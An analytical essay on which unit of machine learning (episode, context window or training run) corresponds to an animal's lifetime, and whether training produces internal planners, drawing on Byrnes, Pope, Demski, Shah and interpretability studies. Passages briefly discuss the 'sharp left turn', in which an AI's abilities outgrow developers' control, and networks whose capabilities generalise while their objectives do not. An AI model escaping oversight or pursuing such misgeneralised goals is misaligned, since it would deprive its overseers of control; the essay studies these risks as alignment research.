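Networks sometimes keep a flexible method they don't need. Ku and colleagues trained networks to label handwritten characters. The networks could copy the label from another example of the same character in the input, or they could store it in their weights, because the labels never changed. When the labels in the input were perfectly reliable, the networks kept copying them, probably because copying was much easier to learn than the labels of 1,623 characters. Similarly, a mouse might keep following the smell of cheese through a maze even if the maze never changed.

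Now suppose that the maze changes every 5,000 updates and that gradient descent needs 500 updates to replace the old route. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the mouse wanders for the full 250 steps during those 500 updates and afterwards takes a route of 20 steps. If the maze changes every *C* updates, the average episode lasts

(500/*C*) × 250 + (1 − 500/*C*) × 20

steps, which is 43 for *C* = 5,000. A network that explores from scratch in every episode might need 60. Tracking the maze by weight updates is then the better method, and at any given moment the network contains a memorised route. The two methods are equal when the maze changes about every 2,900 updates, and exploring is better if it changes more often than that.

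But each gradient descent update optimizes the score on the current maze, not this long-run average, and a memorised route is best on that maze once the network has learned it. The network could therefore keep memorising one maze after another even when an explorer would do better overall. Similarly, Rago and colleagues' simulated populations lost their plasticity after each change of environment and had to adapt again at the next.

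For the slowly changing maze, the prediction depends on whether a lifetime is a training run or an episode. If it is a training run, the maze changes within a lifetime, and the argument from animals predicts flexible behaviour. If it is an episode, the maze stays fixed within each lifetime, and the outer loop can track the slow changes between lifetimes. The episode gives the better prediction here, because updates arrive long before a stored route goes out of date.

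If every episode has a new hidden maze, a stored route is useless. Gradient descent can still store what the mazes have in common, such as a tendency for cheese to lie in dead ends, and a rule for exploring. A mouse that always keeps the wall on its right will reach the cheese in any maze of narrow corridors without loops, and it needs no memory to do so. In mazes with loops, it helps to remember which corridors it has tried. Training therefore favours an exploration rule, together with learning in the network's activity where memory helps. Planning has limited use because the mouse cannot predict what is behind an unexplored corner. The episode ends when the mouse finds the cheese, so the network loses its knowledge of the maze just when that knowledge would have become useful.

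Planning becomes much more valuable if the network sees the whole of each new maze from above. It has never met the layout before, so comparing routes before setting out is a good way to avoid wasting steps on a wrong turn. The maze does not change during an episode, so if the episode is the life, this schedule has no within-lifetime variability of the kind in the original argument. It still gives the strongest reason so far to expect a planner, because each life poses a problem that the outer loop has not already solved, and the network sees enough of that problem for prediction to work.

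### A planner that training produced

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network trained on problems of this kind. It played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. The whole board is visible, and a bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network trained on 250 million steps of play, and its engineers gave it no explicit model of the game or procedure for searching through moves.

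Bush and colleagues first tested whether the network's activity contained information about its future moves. For each square of the board, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the activity at that square which direction the player would next step onto it from and which way the player would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate with the network's activity than with the board alone, so they were not just computing the moves from the board.

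The predicted moves formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one puzzle, the network started on an attractive route, dropped it when it turned out to be blocked and formed a longer one. When Bush and colleagues altered the activity that represented these paths, the network followed the altered plans, which shows that the plans affected its choices.

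The result shows that gradient descent can produce a planner when puzzles are new and fully visible, but not that it usually will. The network had an unusual design, with three rounds of internal computation before each move and an internal layout that matched the squares of the board. Both features probably made planning easier to learn. The researchers also did not compare it with a network trained on a single puzzle, which would have tested whether the variety of puzzles was necessary.

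### A life of several episodes

In the mazes so far, the network's memory resets after each episode. If a hidden maze instead stayed the same for several episodes and the network kept its memory between them, the mouse could explore in the first episode and use what it found in the later ones. Duan and colleagues set up their experiments this way. At the end of each episode the agent returned to a starting state, but the network kept its memory state. After a set number of episodes, which together made up a "trial", the memory reset and the network received a new problem. The outer loop maximised total reward over the whole trial.

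For the mazes, a trial consisted of two episodes. The network could have trained on each of its 1,000 training mazes hundreds of times, so the researchers tested it on 1,000 others. Its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. The second route was the same length as the first or shorter in about 92% of the mazes, although the network occasionally failed to retain the target's location and searched for it again. When the researchers let it continue for three more episodes, its routes stayed at 43 or 44 steps, so it kept most of the improvement but did not improve further.

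It makes more sense to treat the two episodes as a single life, because if each were a separate life, this improvement would mean that one individual had inherited what another had learned. The bandit experiments in *RL²* are an even clearer example, because each pull of an arm counted as an episode. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the network collected an average of 83.5 rewards, compared with 49.9 for random choice and 82.8 for a method designed for such problems. A network that lost its memory after every episode could not have used the results of earlier pulls to choose an arm, and would have collected about 50.

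Researchers use the word "episode" for different units, which is another reason not to rely on it. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, also trained a network to find a goal and return to it several times. They called each journey a trial and the whole series an episode, the reverse of the usage in *RL²*. In both studies, however, the network's memory reset after the whole series. A better rule, then, is that a life ends at the reset, whatever the trainers call the period before it.

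The score also has to cover the same period as the memory. Suppose the memory survived both episodes in a maze, but the trainers gave the first episode no credit for rewards in the second. Training would still favour using a remembered location in the second episode, but not taking extra steps to explore in the first. The series must also be long enough for exploration to gain more reward than it loses, as in the two-armed bandit.

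A network that learns the maze in this way may not benefit from planning if every episode starts from the same square, because it can repeat the route that worked. If the starting square changes, the network may need to work out a new route from what it remembers. Jensen and colleagues moved the agent to a random square each time it reached the goal. The walls were visible and only the goal was hidden, so after one success the network had all the information it needed to plan.

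Jensen and colleagues' network could either take a step, which used 400 milliseconds of a 20-second episode, or imagine a sequence of up to eight moves, which used 120 milliseconds. After training, it imagined moves on about 30% of occasions, and more often when it was far from the goal. Planning was therefore worth the time it took on this schedule. But the ability to imagine moves was built in, and training only determined when the network used it, so the experiment doesn't show whether gradient descent would have produced that ability on its own.

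### What follows for a context window

A context window does what the memory state does in these experiments. If it can hold several episodes, the breaks between them are not resets, and the window corresponds to a lifetime better than an episode does. An episode can also outlast the window. An agent that works on a program for a day may lose its earliest notes before it finishes, so unless they are saved elsewhere, the reset comes in the middle of the episode.

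The timing argument is strong here because, during training, a language model must predict the next word before any update can correct it. In ordinary use, no update follows, so the model can draw only on the window and its existing weights. If windows differ and the earlier text in each helps predict the later text, training should favour learning from the window.

A model can learn something new from its context window without planning. If a user explains a made-up word, the model can use it correctly without comparing any plans. A user who pastes in a railway timetable and asks for the quickest journey with two changes has set a task closer to the visible maze. The timetable contains all the facts, but the model has to combine them into possible journeys and compare their arrival times. The two windows may be equally new to the model, and neither changes while the model reads it. Only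 tasks like the second could lead training to favour a planner, and even then a model that has seen enough similar timetables might manage with simpler rules.

### When the training run is the life

If a lifetime corresponds to a whole training run, the individual learns by gradient descent and engineers do the selecting between runs. The maze that changes every 5,000 updates and the maze that changes every episode both vary within such a lifetime, but the first favours a memorised route and the second favours exploration or planning. Knowing only that the world varied during the run isn't enough to distinguish them. The argument instead predicts that engineers who cannot foresee the data will retain training algorithms that adapt to it and abandon programs with hand-written answers. The popularity of gradient descent fits that prediction, but it would fit equally well if every network trained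 this way were a large table of memorised responses.

A planner at this level would be a training algorithm that predicts the results of several possible changes and chooses among them. Ordinary gradient descent follows the local slope. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski points out that some algorithms come closer to planning. They model which candidates are likely to score well, and if each test takes enough time or computation, it may be worth using the model to plan the next test.

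Engineers also have less to gain from such planning than animals do. Demski distinguishes offline optimization, in which only the final result matters, from online optimization, in which every outcome along the way matters. An animal learns online, since a poisonous berry harms it whether or not it learns from the experience. Training is mostly offline, so a network can lose a million games without harm if the finished model plays well. Planning is valuable partly because it replaces dangerous trials with imagined ones, but most failed trials in training waste only time and computing power.

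Some methods do place an automatic outer loop above the weight updates. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes gradient-based meta-learning, in which a network adapts to each task through a small amount of training. The outer loop then adjusts the network's starting weights so that this adaptation works better on the next tasks. In this case, a life is a short bout of weight updates that ends when the network goes back to the shared starting weights. This version of the training-run reading predicts that gradient descent builds starting weights that suit fast learning. But it gives no particular reason to expect a planner, and an ordinary training run has no such outer loop.

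### From learner to planner

If the life is an episode or a context window, the argument supports the claim that training can favour networks that adjust to what they encounter. The last step, from adjusting to planning, needs a separate justification. Demski distinguishes two kinds of optimization, selection and control. Selection amounts to a search. It tries many options, gets feedback on how good each one is and settles on one. A controller gets only one attempt, and every action affects the outcome. Demski's example of a controller is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to correct its course but cannot fly several courses and keep the best.

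From the outside, a mouse in a maze is always a controller, because it can take only one path. It is a planner only if it also searches internally, as a chess program does when it examines many moves before making one. Demski notes that the best way we know to build very powerful controllers is to put a search inside them. But many effective controllers don't search. A thermostat reacts to the temperature, and a missile may predict where its target will be and calculate its course from a formula. Hubinger's timing argument shows that a network must respond to events before an update arrives, which a controller can do with or without an internal search. Rohin Shah makes a related criticism of the evidence from networks that learn to learn.

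A network can even learn a new maze quickly and choose good routes through it without planning them. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on two kinds of maze with a hidden reward. One was an open five-by-five grid, and the other branched like a tree. For each new maze, the network received a record of earlier wandering through it and had to choose the best move from a given square. Its weights stayed fixed during testing, so it could learn about the maze only from the record.

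In the grid, the network performed almost perfectly once the record contained a single encounter with the reward. When the record contained only a roundabout route, the network chose a shortest route in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for a network choosing at random. Someone who saw only this behaviour could easily conclude that the network was planning.

Fang and Rajan then examined how the network made its choices internally. A network that traces a route to the reward needs information about the squares between its current square and the reward. They measured how much each remembered step influenced the decision, and found that steps near the current square and near the reward mattered, while those in between had little or no effect. When they blocked the network's access to the intermediate steps at the moment of decision, it still chose correctly.

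In the grid, the network appears to have computed the direction of the reward and moved that way, much like the missile. In the tree, it relied on a different regularity. In all but six of the test tree's 127 squares, the best move was to go back towards the root or, at the reward, to stay. The network marked the remembered steps that lay on the path from the root to the reward. If its current square was on that path, it looked up the correct turn. Otherwise it went back towards the root.

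In the tree maze, the network seems to link remembered steps backwards from the reward while it processes the record, so part of the route is ready before it has to choose a move. This could count as planning under a broad definition. But the network does not appear to compare the outcomes of several options, and it had little need to in either maze. A tree has only one direct route between any two squares, and in an open grid it is enough to know the direction of the goal. The experiment therefore shows that learning a new maze does not require planning, but it doesn't show that a network would fail to plan where simpler methods fail.

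Sokoban may be a task of that kind. One box can block the way to another, some pushes cannot be undone, and knowing the direction of a target is little help in getting a box there. This could explain why one network planned and the other did not. The two studies also used different types of network and different training signals, so the comparison is only suggestive. A better test would train the same network on new mazes in every episode and vary only whether a simple rule can solve them.

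A network without internal search could still be dangerous. In a reply to Mikulik, Shah argued that the risk arises when a network's abilities carry over to new situations but its intended objective does not, whether or not it searches internally. Demski thinks a powerful controller could also be severely misaligned, though not as a result of planning a betrayal in advance. Whether a network searches internally still matters for the argument from animals, because its conclusion is specifically that training will produce planners. Each choice of lifetime gives a different version of that conclusion, and different evidence would count against each version.

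| What counts as a life | Variation that matters | What the argument predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One episode, followed by a memory reset | A new situation in each episode | Explorers if the situation is hidden; planners if it is visible and simple rules fail | Networks trained on one fixed maze plan as often as networks trained on new visible mazes |
| Several episodes with shared memory | A new situation in each series, which then stays the same | Networks that explore early and use what they find; planners if the starting point keeps changing | With fixed weights, networks do no better in later episodes, even though the series is long and the score covers all of it |
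| One context window | Differences between windows, with earlier text informative about later text | Learning from the window; planning only for problems that require a comparison of outcomes | Networks trained on unchanging facts learn from new input as well as networks trained on changing ones |
| One training run | Data that engineers cannot foresee | Engineers keep training algorithms that adapt; no prediction about planners inside the network | Engineers return to hand-written answers as their data become more varied |

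## Structural comparisons between lifetimes and units of training

Most writers who compare AI with animals choose a counterpart for the lifetime by resemblance, and few work out what each choice would predict. They look for parts of machine learning that resemble the genome, the newborn, the adult and death. Writers who start from the size of the genome tend to conclude that a life is a training run, while those who start from how a finished model learns during a conversation tend to choose the context window.

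### The genome as training code

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in detail that a lifetime corresponds to a training run. He compared a human to an agent that learns to play Pac-Man. The human genome corresponds to the code that engineers wrote to train and run the agent, learning over a lifetime corresponds to training, and the way an adult thinks corresponds to the trained agent. His comparison leaves out evolution because engineers design the code instead.

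The main support for matching a lifetime to a training run is Byrnes's comparison of the genome with the synapses of the neocortex. The genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so at two bits per letter it fits into about 0.75 gigabytes. If each of 100 trillion synapses stored a single bit, they would hold 12.5 terabytes, almost 17,000 times as much. Training code is also much smaller than the weights it produces. A few files of code can produce a network such as GPT-3, an early large language model with 175 billion weights.

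In his later correction about synapse counts, Byrnes gives the example of a hundred trillion synapses arranged in a perfectly regular grid. They would store nothing, because one short rule would describe them all.

A training run resembles a lifetime in how much information is inherited, but not in what the individual can do at the start. A genome of this size cannot specify a brain connection by connection, but it can contain short rules with large effects, so a newborn may still be very capable. In *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), an interview with Patel, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave the example of a zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of being born. Byrnes allows for this by separating the instincts and capabilities that animals have at birth from knowledge, which he defines as a web of connected concepts. On his definition, animals are born with no knowledge. That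 may be a reasonable use of the word, but the argument from animals depends on how much an individual still has to learn for itself, and a newborn zebra has far less to learn than a network with random weights.

It also lacks a blind outer loop. One reader suggested restoring evolution to the table by adding a row in which code libraries evolve over thousands of days as companies and researchers keep the better ones. Byrnes accepts that an automated search over a program's settings would parallel evolution. But that search adjusts a handful of numbers in an algorithm that people designed and understand, whereas natural selection produced the brain without any understanding.

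Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion, that gradient descent resembles evolution in the kind of structure it creates, regardless of how much information it stores. Reinforcement learning can turn the first layers of a network into vision layers and another region into a language module, much as evolution laid out the regions of the brain. Byrnes replied that hundreds or perhaps a few thousand bits would be enough to specify how the regions connect, and that engineers could supply them. Both resemblances are real but support opposite conclusions, which is a weakness of arguing from resemblance.

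### Who does the learning after training

To test whether AI development would repeat the pattern of evolution, Byrnes asked how a very capable AI would come to understand things it had not encountered before, and distinguished five cases.

| Case | What the inner algorithm starts with | What extends its understanding | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it has learned so far | The outer algorithm, which keeps editing it while it works | A person learning during life |
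| 2 | Nothing, because each edit by the outer algorithm restarts it from scratch | The inner algorithm alone | The evolution of the human brain |
| 3 | Knowledge that engineers carry over from an earlier version | The inner algorithm alone | None |
| 4 | Knowledge that people built in | The inner algorithm alone | None |
| 5 | Knowledge that the outer algorithm built | The inner algorithm alone | GPT-3, in part |

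Human beings appear in two rows. In the first, the outer algorithm is the learning rule a person is born with, and the inner one is the person's current ideas and habits. In the second, the outer algorithm is evolution and the inner one is the whole brain. Biology alone doesn't determine where to draw the line between the outer and inner algorithms, which is partly why careful writers can match them to machine learning differently.

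Byrnes expects advanced AI to keep editing itself while it works, as a person does. He thinks developers will not repeatedly restart from scratch, as evolution does, because each restart would take too long. A human child needs years to develop a common-sense picture of the world. If an early AI needed one year, ten years of consecutive runs would give the outer loop, which compares runs, only ten results, or ten bits of information if each result showed only which of two versions did better. That might be enough to tune a few settings but not to invent a method of learning. Engineers would instead inspect each run, form hypotheses and test them on a small scale. The training run is thus long enough to resemble a life, but there are too few runs for anything like natural selection to work on them.

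Language models belong mainly in the last row, which Byrnes considered the weakest part of his argument. One of his two reasons to doubt that such systems would become good learners was that knowing competes with learning, as in the biology textbook example. Trainers can easily reward knowledge alone by setting a quiz and withholding the book, but they have no equally simple way to reward learning alone.

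Wang, Jiang and Linzen's experiment with made-up words suggests a way to keep training from storing answers in the weights, because no stored meaning fitted every use of the placeholder. Content that changes from one context window to the next has the same effect as a small genome, since both keep the answer out of what the individual inherits. This does not work for most facts in a biology textbook, which stay the same across windows, so training still favors storing them in the weights.

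The other reason was that developers would have to solve one problem twice. Suppose a person has learned that demand usually falls when prices rise, and then reads that minimum wages often cause no unemployment. The person reconciles the two ideas by the same process at school as at work. If a model's weights are fixed after training, gradient descent would have to do this during training, and the network's activity would have to do it in use. Rohin Shah objected in the comments that GPT-3 could already learn from a few examples in its prompt, and that a model with an external memory might learn linear algebra without any change to its weights. Byrnes answered that a bicycle mechanic learns thousands of connected details about chains and gears, and recalls the right one when it is needed. He thought a growing collection of notes would hinder a model. Agents that keep notes now make it possible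 to test this.

According to Shah, the central disagreement is whether a reasonably efficient general AI would have to change its own weights after training. If it would, a context window is too small to correspond to a lifetime, because a lifetime has to include weight updates. Otherwise, a context window could correspond to a lifetime, perhaps with some saved notes.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejects both the training run and the context window as counterparts to an animal's lifetime. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and that nothing in nature supplies them with examples of the correct action. A language model learns from such examples, which will never be available in its "normal life". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton added that all learning is continual,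 and that a model whose weights stay fixed in use is not learning. On this account, a model learns only during the training run, before the context window gives it something like a normal life.

Sutton's complaint about training identifies a real difference. Patel replied that school is also a kind of training, but Sutton pointed out that squirrels do without it, and an argument about animals in general cannot rely on school. His complaint about windows depends more on how he defines learning. Duan and colleagues' network found shorter routes on its second visit to a maze while its weights stayed fixed, and most people would call that learning. Javed, who founded a company with Sutton, told Sequoia Capital that new context changes a model's state, and that the model has merely learned beforehand how to respond to such changes. An animal is similar, since evolution gave it the rules by which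 experience changes its brain.

### What the end of a life erases

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also prefers to compare human learning with training, and bases much of the argument on death. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow its developers' means of controlling it. People who expect one often point to human history, because humans changed slowly for millions of years and then built a technological civilisation in a few thousand.

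Pope argues that human culture caused that leap by preserving some of what people learned during their lifetimes, so no sudden improvement in the brain was necessary. If a brain makes two small learning updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates before evolution makes one. In most species, the results are lost at death, but human culture passes some of them on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution did.

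Pope argues that AI training has no such reserve to release, because developers put most of their computing power into one long run in which every update builds on the last. They do not run a learner through billions of updates, adjust the outer loop once and then delete the learner. When researchers have nested one training process inside another, the imbalance between the inner and outer loops was small. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on its inner loop as on its outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

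Developers usually discard the weights when they start a new model. Pope acknowledges this but replies that each leading model uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the old work would save little. If every run uses ten times as much as the one before, for example, all the earlier runs together come to about 11% of the newest. Sutton expects developers to stop starting over. He told Sequoia Capital that future agents could be copied and go on learning from where they were, which would save the expense of retraining them. If agents are copied this way, the end of a training run no longer corresponds to an animal's death, so this resemblance between runs and lifetimes depends on what developers find economical.

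Pope's argument is less convincing for the context window. The wipe that Pope finds missing from AI training occurs one level further down, in the network's memory, which training clears an enormous number of times. However, the window is much shorter than a lifetime. Some language models now accept a million tokens (words or pieces of words), but even if each one counted as a learning step, the life in Pope's estimate would be 1,200 times longer.

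This difference matters a great deal for whether AI will repeat humanity's sudden leap, but much less for whether training produces planners. The Sokoban network formed and revised its plans within a single puzzle, in far fewer than a billion steps.

### The window as a life

Buckman argues that a lifetime corresponds to a context window by listing ways in which training a network is unlike human learning. A network is trained before it is used, whereas people have no separate training phase. A language model is trained on several orders of magnitude more text than a person with similar command of the language reads. People can learn a skill from an explanation or a handful of examples, but gradient descent needs a large dataset. Training a network on one skill can also ruin its performance on another, while human skills fade gradually.

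All four differences shrink if gradient descent corresponds to evolution and in-context learning to human learning. Evolution, like gradient descent, took an immense amount of experience, compressed it slowly (in this case into DNA), and can lose old abilities. A trained model, like a person, can learn a new skill from an explanation within one conversation. Buckman adds that, under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness, the direction in which fitness rises fastest. In the equation biologists commonly use, however, the change also depends on how much each trait varies and which traits vary together, so a population may change in a different direction from the gradient.

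Buckman concedes that language models have more parameters than human DNA can hold, and that at the start of a conversation they are far more capable than a baby. Byrnes compares a lifetime to a training run because of these same properties. One reader replied that the "real" model inside a network is probably much smaller than the number of weights suggests, because engineers use densely connected layers to suit their hardware. This resembles the correction about synapses, and it may be right. But if each weight takes two bytes, the model inside a network of 70 billion weights would have to be nearly 200 times smaller than the network to fit into a human genome.

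A short post called *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* defended nearly the same correspondence as Buckman and then withdrew it. A friend of the author had remarked that children learn language from much less data than ChatGPT needed. The post argued that ChatGPT's training should instead be compared with evolution, and that the model's ability to learn should be judged by how well it uses the earlier parts of a long conversation. On this view, the weights correspond to DNA, and the model's internal record of the conversation so far corresponds to what a person knows.

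The post accepted the odd consequence that ChatGPT would know Lincoln was a US president only in the way that a child knows to pull its hand away from a hot oven. But a reflex produces one response to one kind of event, whereas a model can use the fact about Lincoln in a quiz, a timeline or a short story, so its weights contain things that behave much more like learned facts than like reflexes.

A commenter on *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* argued that a context window stores too little to correspond to a lifetime of experience and is closer to a person's short-term memory. The commenter estimated that about 99.9% of what people know, measured in synapses, comes from their own experience, because so little can pass through the genome. In a neural network, by contrast, the weights hold far more than can fit into a context window.

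The mismatch is large by a rough estimate that assumes a language model with 70 billion two-byte weights, a megabyte of training code, and four bytes of text per token.

| Proposed life | Inherited | Acquired | Acquired compared with inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's life | Genome: 0.75 GB | Synapses: 12.5 TB at one bit each | About 17,000 times larger |
| A training run | Code: 1 MB | Weights: 140 GB | About 140,000 times larger |
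| A window of a million tokens | Weights: 140 GB | Text: 4 MB | About 35,000 times smaller |

These figures are storage capacities, so they are a poor measure of how much a person or model knows. But even with an error of a factor of a thousand in any row, the person and the training run would still acquire far more than they inherit, and the context window far less.

A network stores much more data about each token than the token itself, but this doesn't make the context window hold a lifetime's worth of new facts. Patel calculated that a version of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, stores about 320 kilobytes of internal activity for every token in its window, 35 million times as much as its weights gained from each token in training. At that rate a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes, more than the weights. But a computer can reproduce this activity exactly from the text and the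 weights, so it contains no information beyond theirs. The activity does make the text easier for the network to use, which may explain why learning in the window seems so quick.

The post's author at first resisted the storage objection, arguing that a short program can expand into a very long list of machine instructions, so ten megabytes of well-written code might specify much of a person, and that many synapses may be redundant. The author later added a note at the top of the post withdrawing endorsement of most of it and listing mistakes. The post had assumed, without examining the claim, that children hear too little language to learn it without a great deal of help from evolution. It had also mentioned only in passing that children take in a huge amount of information that isn't language. Human learning combines several kinds of memory with learning skills that people themselves acquire,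 and nothing in machine learning has the same arrangement.

The list also distinguishes the strength of an inherited tendency from its complexity. A rule such as "avoid anything that smells rotten" takes little storage but strongly affects behaviour, while a detailed map takes a lot of storage and may hardly affect it. The storage objection concerns complexity, so it leaves open how strongly evolution guides what a child learns. The author did not switch to the training run either, and concludes in the retraction that comparisons with people are useful mostly for finding what differs.

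### Lives with learning inside them

Animals have at least three learning loops, whereas both matches assume two. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Jane Wang, 2020) describes these loops as nested. Evolution is the slowest and supplies knowledge that applies almost everywhere, such as an intuitive grasp of how objects move. Over a lifetime, an individual learns the general structure of its tasks, such as how to find its way around cities. The fastest learning takes place within one task, as when a visitor looks for a particular restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Each level makes the one below it faster. For example, a visitor who already knows how cities work has much less to learn when looking for the restaurant.

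Place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is in one particular spot, depend on both evolution and learning. An animal is born with the tendency to form them and then learns which places they stand for. Faster levels of adaptation, such as learning, can also influence slower ones, such as evolution. In the Baldwin effect, individuals that quickly learn a useful behaviour leave more offspring, so selection favours the genes that helped them learn it.

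If this picture is right, a context window may correspond to one evening's search for a restaurant, a small part of a life. Gradient descent then has to supply both what an animal inherits and what it learns over its lifetime, and the weights don't show which is which. Jane Wang notes that deep networks typically start with random weights and very weak built-in tendencies, so engineers must either design such tendencies by hand or let the network learn them.

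Dario Amodei places training between evolution and human learning. In February 2026 he told Patel (*Dario Amodei*) that in-context learning lies between long-term and short-term human learning. He reasoned that models start close to a blank slate, unlike a human brain, and train on trillions of words, far more than any person reads. Once trained, however, they adapt very well within a long context.

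Patel argued that if training is like evolution and the finished model learns quickly on the spot, developers should not need to build special practice environments for ordinary office software. Amodei answered that the aim is to train on enough different tasks for the model to generalise, without covering every skill. His answer is reasonable, but it would be equally reasonable if training were a kind of education, so the practice environments are poor evidence for either comparison.

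Karpathy calls pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, a "crappy evolution" because it is a practical way to reach a starting point with a lot built in. But he told Patel that the results are more like ghosts than animals, because they come from imitating what people have written. Patel objected that evolution cannot pass on much knowledge through DNA and instead passes on an algorithm for acquiring it. Karpathy partly agreed. He said that pretraining fills the network with knowledge and, separately, builds the internal circuits that allow in-context learning. Only the second resembles what Patel thinks evolution did. Karpathy suspects that the knowledge hinders the network, and would like to remove much of it and keep a "cognitive core". This is close to Byrnes's worry that a network with too much knowledge has little pressure to learn.

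In the same interview, Karpathy compared the context window to working memory and the contents of the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. His comparisons match pretraining to evolution and the context window to what a person has in mind at the moment, so nothing corresponds to the years of learning in between. He also listed continual learning among the abilities that current agents lack.

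Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and SSI, told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that pretraining has no human analogue. Patel suggested two candidates, roughly the first 15 years of a person's life and three billion years of evolution. Sutskever thought that pretraining is meant to fill both roles but differs greatly from each. He said that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining and knows much less than a model, but understands it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

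Sutskever also suggested a way to separate what people inherit from how well they learn. Vision and movement have mattered to our ancestors for many millions of years, so evolution may have helped us greatly with them. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but could already recognize cars by sight at age five. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. If people learn these quickly and reliably too, Sutskever argues, their advantage probably comes from a better way of learning. This evidence is not conclusive, because a new skill can draw on old abilities, as reading draws on vision. But if he is right, pretraining lacks part of what evolution supplied, however much knowledge it puts into the weights.

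Even if the loops are nested, the argument from animals can be applied to each pair of neighbouring loops by asking what the slower loop leaves for the faster one to do. The answer for evolution and childhood may differ from the answer for childhood and an evening in a strange city, and only some pairs may favour a planner.

### Which properties can go together

Training episodes, context windows and training runs can be compared on five properties, one of which is the outer loop, the process that makes changes from one unit to the next. The outer loop is gradient descent for episodes and context windows, and the work of engineers for training runs.

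| Property of an animal's life | Training episode | Context window | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherits little stored information | Poor match: inherits all the weights | Poor match: inherits all the weights | Good match: inherits a small amount of code |
| Starts with useful abilities but little factual knowledge | Changes during training, from no abilities to many | Partial match: has the abilities, but also a vast stock of facts | Poor match: random weights can do nothing useful |
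| Loses what it learned at the end | Good match if the memory resets | Good match unless something saves the contents | Partial match: developers may discard the weights or copy them |
| Lasts long enough for a great deal of learning | Usually a poor match, though some tasks take a day | Partial match: up to about a million tokens | Good match: months of training on trillions of tokens |
| Selection sees only how the whole life turned out | Good match where one score covers the episode | Poor match in pretraining, which scores every token; better where one score covers the window | Partial match: engineers judge the result, but also watch the run and understand some of it |

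Of the three units, the episode best matches a lifetime in how coarse its feedback is. As Sutskever describes current reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of actions before it produces a solution, and the trainers' grade for that solution then applies to every action. Natural selection is similarly coarse, since an animal's number of surviving offspring reflects all its traits and decisions at once. In pretraining, by contrast, the model is corrected on each token.

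No candidate matches a lifetime on every property, and some mismatches are hard to fix because reducing one makes another worse. A zebra inherits less than a gigabyte of genetic information and can run within minutes of birth. Machine learning has no routine way to get so much ability from so little storage. If the code is treated as the inheritance, it is small, but the network can't do anything useful at the start. A network that inherits trained weights is capable from the start because it has a hundred gigabytes or more to draw on, but those weights also contain most of the facts it will know.

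Length and reset also conflict. An agent that saves notes when its window fills up can keep learning for longer than one window allows, but the notes survive the event that was supposed to count as its death. Human culture has the same effect, as Pope's calculation shows, so an incomplete reset does not by itself make the comparison fail. However, an observer can no longer find the end of a life just by looking for the end of a window.

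The last conflict is between long lives and selection by outcome. One score per life gives the outer loop little information, so it needs many lives. Evolution had billions of years and large populations living at the same time. Engineers who train one large model at a time cannot wait for thousands of results, so they examine the run in progress and use their judgement. Gradient descent can use many lives if each is as short as a maze attempt or a conversation. The units that developers use today can hardly combine a life of human length with an outer loop that selects among many lives by outcome alone.

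Counting the matches would settle little, because the argument from animals does not depend equally on all five properties. In that argument, the small genome explains why evolution could not store every answer, but content that changes from life to life can also prevent that. Length matters only relative to the task, since 500 steps may be ample for a small maze and far too few for learning a trade. The argument does depend on an outer loop that acts too late to help the individual, and on a reset that makes the next individual learn again. Episodes and context windows can have both. A training run's proportions are closer to a lifetime's, but gradient descent corrects the network throughout the run, and selection between runs is much less blind than evolution.

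## Simulated prefrontal networks that learn to learn

A simulation can easily include both an outer loop that acts too late to help the individual and a reset that makes learning start again. The best-known example is *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018), which proposed that one part of the brain trains another to learn by itself, and tested the idea on simulated networks. Both loops run within one animal's life, and evolution plays no part. Some readers nevertheless took the results as a sign that training readily produces mesa-optimizers.

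### How dopamine could train a learner

Some brain cells release more dopamine when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. If a monkey expects 0.3 drops of juice on average, the prediction error is 0.7 when it receives one drop and −0.3 when it receives none. In the standard account, this error strengthens or weakens the connections that produced the monkey's last action. This is *model-free* learning, which records how much reward each action has brought without predicting what the action will lead to.

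Two findings fit that account badly. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, keep track of recent choices and rewards and update from one trial to the next, as if they ran a learning procedure of their own. Dopamine responses also reflect rules that an animal could not have learned by simple trial and error. In one experiment, only one of two targets gave a reward at a time, and the two occasionally switched roles. Once a monkey had found that one target's reward had changed, its dopamine response to the other target changed too, before it had any new experience of that target.

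Wang and colleagues explain both findings with three premises:

1. The prefrontal cortex and the deeper structures connected to it form a recurrent network, in which activity at one moment feeds into activity at the next and so serves as a memory. The network receives what the animal perceives, along with its last action and the resulting reward.
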